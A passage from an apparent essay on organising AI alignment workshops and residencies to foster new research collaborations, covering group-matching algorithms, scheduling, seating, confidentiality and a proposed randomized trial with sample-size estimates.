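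An organiser can at least leave time for second conversations before people go home. Another simple step is to record what participants need and circulate the list afterwards. *Science Speed Dating to Spur Inter-Institutional Collaborative Research* (Chang, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a 90-minute session for health researchers that did this. Each participant spent one of their three minutes saying what their research needed, such as samples or a mentor, while moderators took notes. Participants rated the session 4.3 out of 5, but Chang and colleagues do not yet know whether it led to collaborations.

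### Linking distant subfields

Connecting people in distant fields is the hardest aim and the one with the least evidence. Short talks and a shared room did almost nothing, while the more encouraging results came from start-ups that were neighbours for months. An organiser with this aim should probably budget for several meetings of the same people, which costs far more than adding a mixed session to a workshop.

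Matching people by what they need instead of by topic may help. *Emerging Methods and Tools for Sparking New Global Creative Networks* (2015) describes how the University of Michigan did this at the launch of an institute. Some matches paired a researcher who needed a method with one who could share expertise in it, and the organisers used publication and grant records to rule out past collaborators. In alignment, a governance researcher might need somebody to check whether a proposed audit is technically possible, and an evaluation researcher could do that without any background in governance.

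Vaggi, Schiavinotto and colleagues (2014), in *A network approach to mixing delegates at meetings*, tried two ways of matching people at a two-day meeting of 40 biologists, physicists and modellers. In one 90-minute session, people had five 15-minute conversations with partners who had little in common with them. In another, the organisers matched people who knew a method with people who wanted to learn it. More than half of those who answered a questionnaire said this second session had led to new collaborations. These were first impressions, and the study had no comparison group.

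Mutual acquaintances can also introduce people. *Academic match-makers in sociology* (2026) studies researchers who bring others together on a paper, and reports that more than 70% of such papers had only one match-maker. Half of the scientists with over 100 publications had played this role. Asking two or three well-connected guests to make introductions takes very little effort, though nobody seems to have tested it as a workshop format.

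### Three days with 60 people

A workshop of 60 people contains 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs. Splitting everyone into 15 groups of four covers 90 pairs per round, six in each group. Eight rounds over four hours cover 720 pairs, or 41%, if no pair repeats, so each person meets 24 of the other 59.

*Catalyzing collaborations* allows a first estimate of what one round among strangers might produce. At the Scialog it examined, 15% of stranger pairs who shared a small group joined the same team, against 1.7% of those who didn't:

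90 × 0.15 = 13.5 collaborating pairs, against 90 × 0.017 = 1.5

The gain of 12 pairs is much too high for most events. If the same rates held for all eight rounds, 126 pairs would work together, or 7.1% of the total, which is more than at any of the four Scialogs in the study. People have time for only so many partners, so later rounds must add less than the first.

An alignment workshop without grant money also lacks Scialog's deadline and ban on old partners, so its organizers should expect far fewer extra collaborations, even from the first round. At the Harvard rate of 0.12 percentage points per pair, a round of 90 pairs would produce only about 0.1 extra collaborations. Small groups may well do better than a shared room, but one extra collaboration per round would be a good result.

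With expectations that low, the time after the groups matters as much as the groups. A sensible timetable would have four rounds of groups on each of the first two mornings, after a few short talks so that people know who works on what. The afternoons could be for one-on-ones that people book after meeting in a group, and for sessions that participants propose. The third day could be almost empty, for people who want to start something.

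### Building the groups

The first step is to survey participants about who knows whom, as Scialog does. Nearly everyone completes Scialog's survey. Scialog also lets participants name up to two people they consider essential for a discussion topic. Vaggi and colleagues asked participants about past collaborations and found that both people reported the collaboration in only 51% of cases, so an organiser should count a tie if either person reports it.

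The next step is to score each possible pair. Vaggi and colleagues used a weighted sum:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × closeness

Similarity measures how much two people's methods overlap, and closeness is higher when fewer steps separate them in the network of past collaborations. A computer then chose the pairs with the lowest total score. The organisers set α at 0.9 because, in simulations, a few rounds connected the network well at almost any value of α, but a high α introduced people to more new methods.

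This score favours the people with least in common, whom the evidence from Harvard and Confer gives an organiser reason to avoid. A small change would aim for moderate overlap instead:

cost = |*s* − *t*| + *k*

Here *s* is the number of topics both people ticked divided by the number at least one of them ticked, *t* is a target, and *k* is a penalty for knowing each other. Suppose *t* is one third and *k* is 0 for strangers and 0.5 for people who have discussed research. Two strangers who each tick four topics and share two have an overlap of 2 ÷ 6, so their total penalty is 0. Two strangers with no topics in common have a total penalty of 0.33. Two people who have discussed research and tick the same four topics have a total penalty of 0.67 + 0.5 = 1.17. The program rules out past collaborators.

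The right target is unknown, and the evidence for moderate overlap is thin, so the score is most useful for avoiding extremes. The survey's wording also matters, since two subfields may use different names for the same problem. *Improving on legacy conferences by moving online* reports that the online conference Neuromatch used software to compare attendees' abstracts instead of giving them a topic survey, but comparing wording is likely to miss matches between people who use different names for the same problem.

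The last step is to arrange everyone into rounds so that no two people meet twice. Mathematicians call this the social golfer problem, after a 1998 question about how many weeks 32 golfers could play in fours before two had to meet again (the answer is ten). *Combinatorial solutions to the Social Golfer Problem* (Miller, Valkov and Abel, 2025) gives schedules for up to 150 people and offers a web tool. Sixty people in fours can have at most 19 rounds, because each round uses up three of a person's 59 possible partners. If two people drop out, the remaining 58 can still have 14 rounds, in twelve groups of four and two of five.

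These schedules use numbers in place of names, and an organiser can assign the numbers to people in any order without creating a repeat. A program can start with a random assignment, swap two people's numbers, keep the swap if it lowers the total penalty, and continue until no swap helps. Scialog's simulated annealing is a more thorough version of this search.

Organisers who don't want to write a program can use GroupSelect, which the nonprofit Sortition Foundation developed for citizens' assemblies. Barrett, Verpoort and Gal (2024), in *A New Heuristic Algorithm for Balanced Deliberation Groups*, explain that GroupSelect trades off a balanced mix of people at each table against the number of new meetings between participants, using a weight that the user sets. Asking for balance on too many traits leaves few possible arrangements and so fewer new meetings. Subfield, seniority and employer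 are probably enough for an alignment workshop. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that the mathematics of choosing assembly members is more mature than that of dividing them into productive groups, so any of these rules is partly guesswork.

### Residencies

The organiser of a residency decides where people sit for weeks. The start-ups that learned from each other were mostly within 20 metres, or had a kitchen between them, so people on different floors may learn little more from each other than people in different buildings. A residency could seat people from different projects near each other and put the coffee where they all have to pass it. The evidence that sitting close together helps spread software tools is fairly good, but it is weaker for research ideas. This seating plan has little downside, except that people on the same project may have to walk to talk to each other.

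Meals are another chance to mix people. At weekly meetings at Oberwolfach, a mathematics institute in Germany, each guest has a napkin holder with their name on it. Vaggi and colleagues report that the institute places these at random seats for every meal. Residents might accept this more readily than assigned discussion groups, since they have to eat anyway.

Regular paired conversations have stronger support, though the evidence comes from sales staff and company owners. Half an hour a week for ten weeks would take five hours of each resident's time. A useful prompt would be to ask what each person is stuck on and what they have already tried. Changing partners every week spreads contact more widely, while keeping one partner builds more trust, as the regular groups in Nanchang did. Changing partners halfway through is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has tested it with researchers.

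Ten weeks is long enough to pass on techniques. It is probably too short to judge collaborations, which took at least two years to appear at Jussieu. A longer stay gives collaborations more time to form, but each extra month means paying for a desk, a salary and rent. Organisers who can't afford that could pay for a few return visits instead.

The experiments on intermittent contact suggest that residents with the same problem may also benefit from working on it separately for a few weeks before they compare results. They can still help each other with code or talk over lunch.

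### Time, choice and confidentiality

A fair objection to assigned meetings is that researchers' time is scarce. At a 60-person workshop, one round of small groups takes 30 hours of participants' time in total. At Scialog's rates, that is two and a half hours for each extra collaborating pair, but at Harvard's it is about 280. Nobody knows where an alignment workshop falls in that range, so the objection is strongest against long or compulsory programmes. More than half of MATS participants wanted fewer assigned discussions when these took up to half a day a week. Short rounds limit the time lost to a bad match, and an organiser could excuse senior researchers, who get more requests than they can accept, from half the rounds.

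Many people also prefer to choose whom they meet, and they know things about their own needs that no survey covers. *Evaluation of a mentorship matchmaking event at an academic research institution* describes a mentoring event at the University of California, San Francisco, where the organisers sent everyone a list of registrants, asked them to name five people they wanted to meet, and used an algorithm to match them on these choices and their research interests. The drawback is that people mostly name those they can already see would be useful to meet. An organiser could arrange half the meetings this way and assign the rest, telling each person why they were matched.

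Confidential work is harder to accommodate. Staff at AI companies may be unable to describe their most relevant results, and Zajdela and Landry mention that secrecy similarly hinders teamwork in intelligence agencies. Better group assignment can't remove this restriction, but it can help with a milder one, since GroupSelect can seat together people who do not agree to recording. An alignment workshop could use the same feature for tables where nobody takes notes. If the restricted participants fill those tables exactly, though, they will never meet anyone else, so Barrett and colleagues recommend allowing more tables than the minimum. Asking each participant to bring one problem that their employer lets them discuss would also help. Two people can agree more easily than four on what to keep private, which is a good reason to leave time for one-on-ones.

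### A trial that alignment events could share

With little extra effort, alignment organisers could test whether assigned groups lead to new collaborations. Before the workshop, they would use a program to generate 1,000 schedules that meet their rules, then pick one at random. Six months later, they would ask participants whom they had started working with. After 24 months, they would search for joint papers, forum posts and grant applications. They would then compare pairs who had been assigned to the same group with pairs who had not, including anyone who skipped a session.

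The organisers can use the other 999 schedules to test whether sharing a group affects collaboration. If it makes no difference, the same people would have collaborated under any schedule. The organisers can therefore calculate the gap in collaboration between "same group" and "different group" pairs under each unused schedule and see how often it is as large as the real one. The Scialog study made a similar comparison, but its organisers had picked the schedule by judgement.

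It takes more care to answer narrower questions, such as whether sitting with a governance researcher changes what an interpretability researcher does next. Simply shuffling who counts as having met whom can produce combinations that no seating plan allows. Basse, Ding and colleagues (2019) show in *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* that in many designs the shuffling is valid if it only swaps people of the same type. They provide free software for this method and apply it to the company owners in Nanchang.

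The main difficulty is the number of pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, each side of the comparison needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of pairs who collaborate without and with a shared group. The Berlin retreat had 2,211 pairs and at most seven reported collaborations, which suggests a baseline of about 0.3%. The table assumes 60-person workshops with eight rounds each, and so 720 same-group pairs per workshop.

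| Collaborate without a shared group | Collaborate with one | Pairs needed per side | Workshops needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (Scialog) | 15% | 64 | 1 |
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 2,600 | 4 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 7,800 | 11 |
| 0.3% | 0.45% | 26,000 | 37 |

If groups worked as well as they did at Scialog, one workshop would be enough to detect the effect, but if they only doubled the collaboration rate, it would take about eleven. The real number is likely to be higher, because the formula treats pairs as independent, when one keen collaborator can raise the rate in all 59 pairs they belong to. Larger events don't help much, because people can take on only a few projects however many others attend. At a 200-person workshop, the baseline might be 0.1%, and detecting a doubling would still take about ten events.

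Several organisers would therefore have to pool their data and agree on the rounds, the definition of a collaboration and the survey questions. The survey can tolerate some missing replies, because either member of a pair can report a joint project. At the opioid meeting, only 27% of people answered after six months, but if they answered independently of each other, their replies would still cover 47% of pairs.

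This trial would show whether assigned groups change who works with whom, but not whether they increase the total amount of collaboration, because a new partner may replace an old one. To test that, organisers would have to choose at random which workshops use assigned groups and which leave the time free, and this would take even more events. A weaker substitute is to compare people who came with people who were invited but stayed away, as *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2013) does for the Dagstuhl computer science seminars in Germany. Most organisers already have the names, but people who turn down an invitation may be busier or already have all the collaborators they want.
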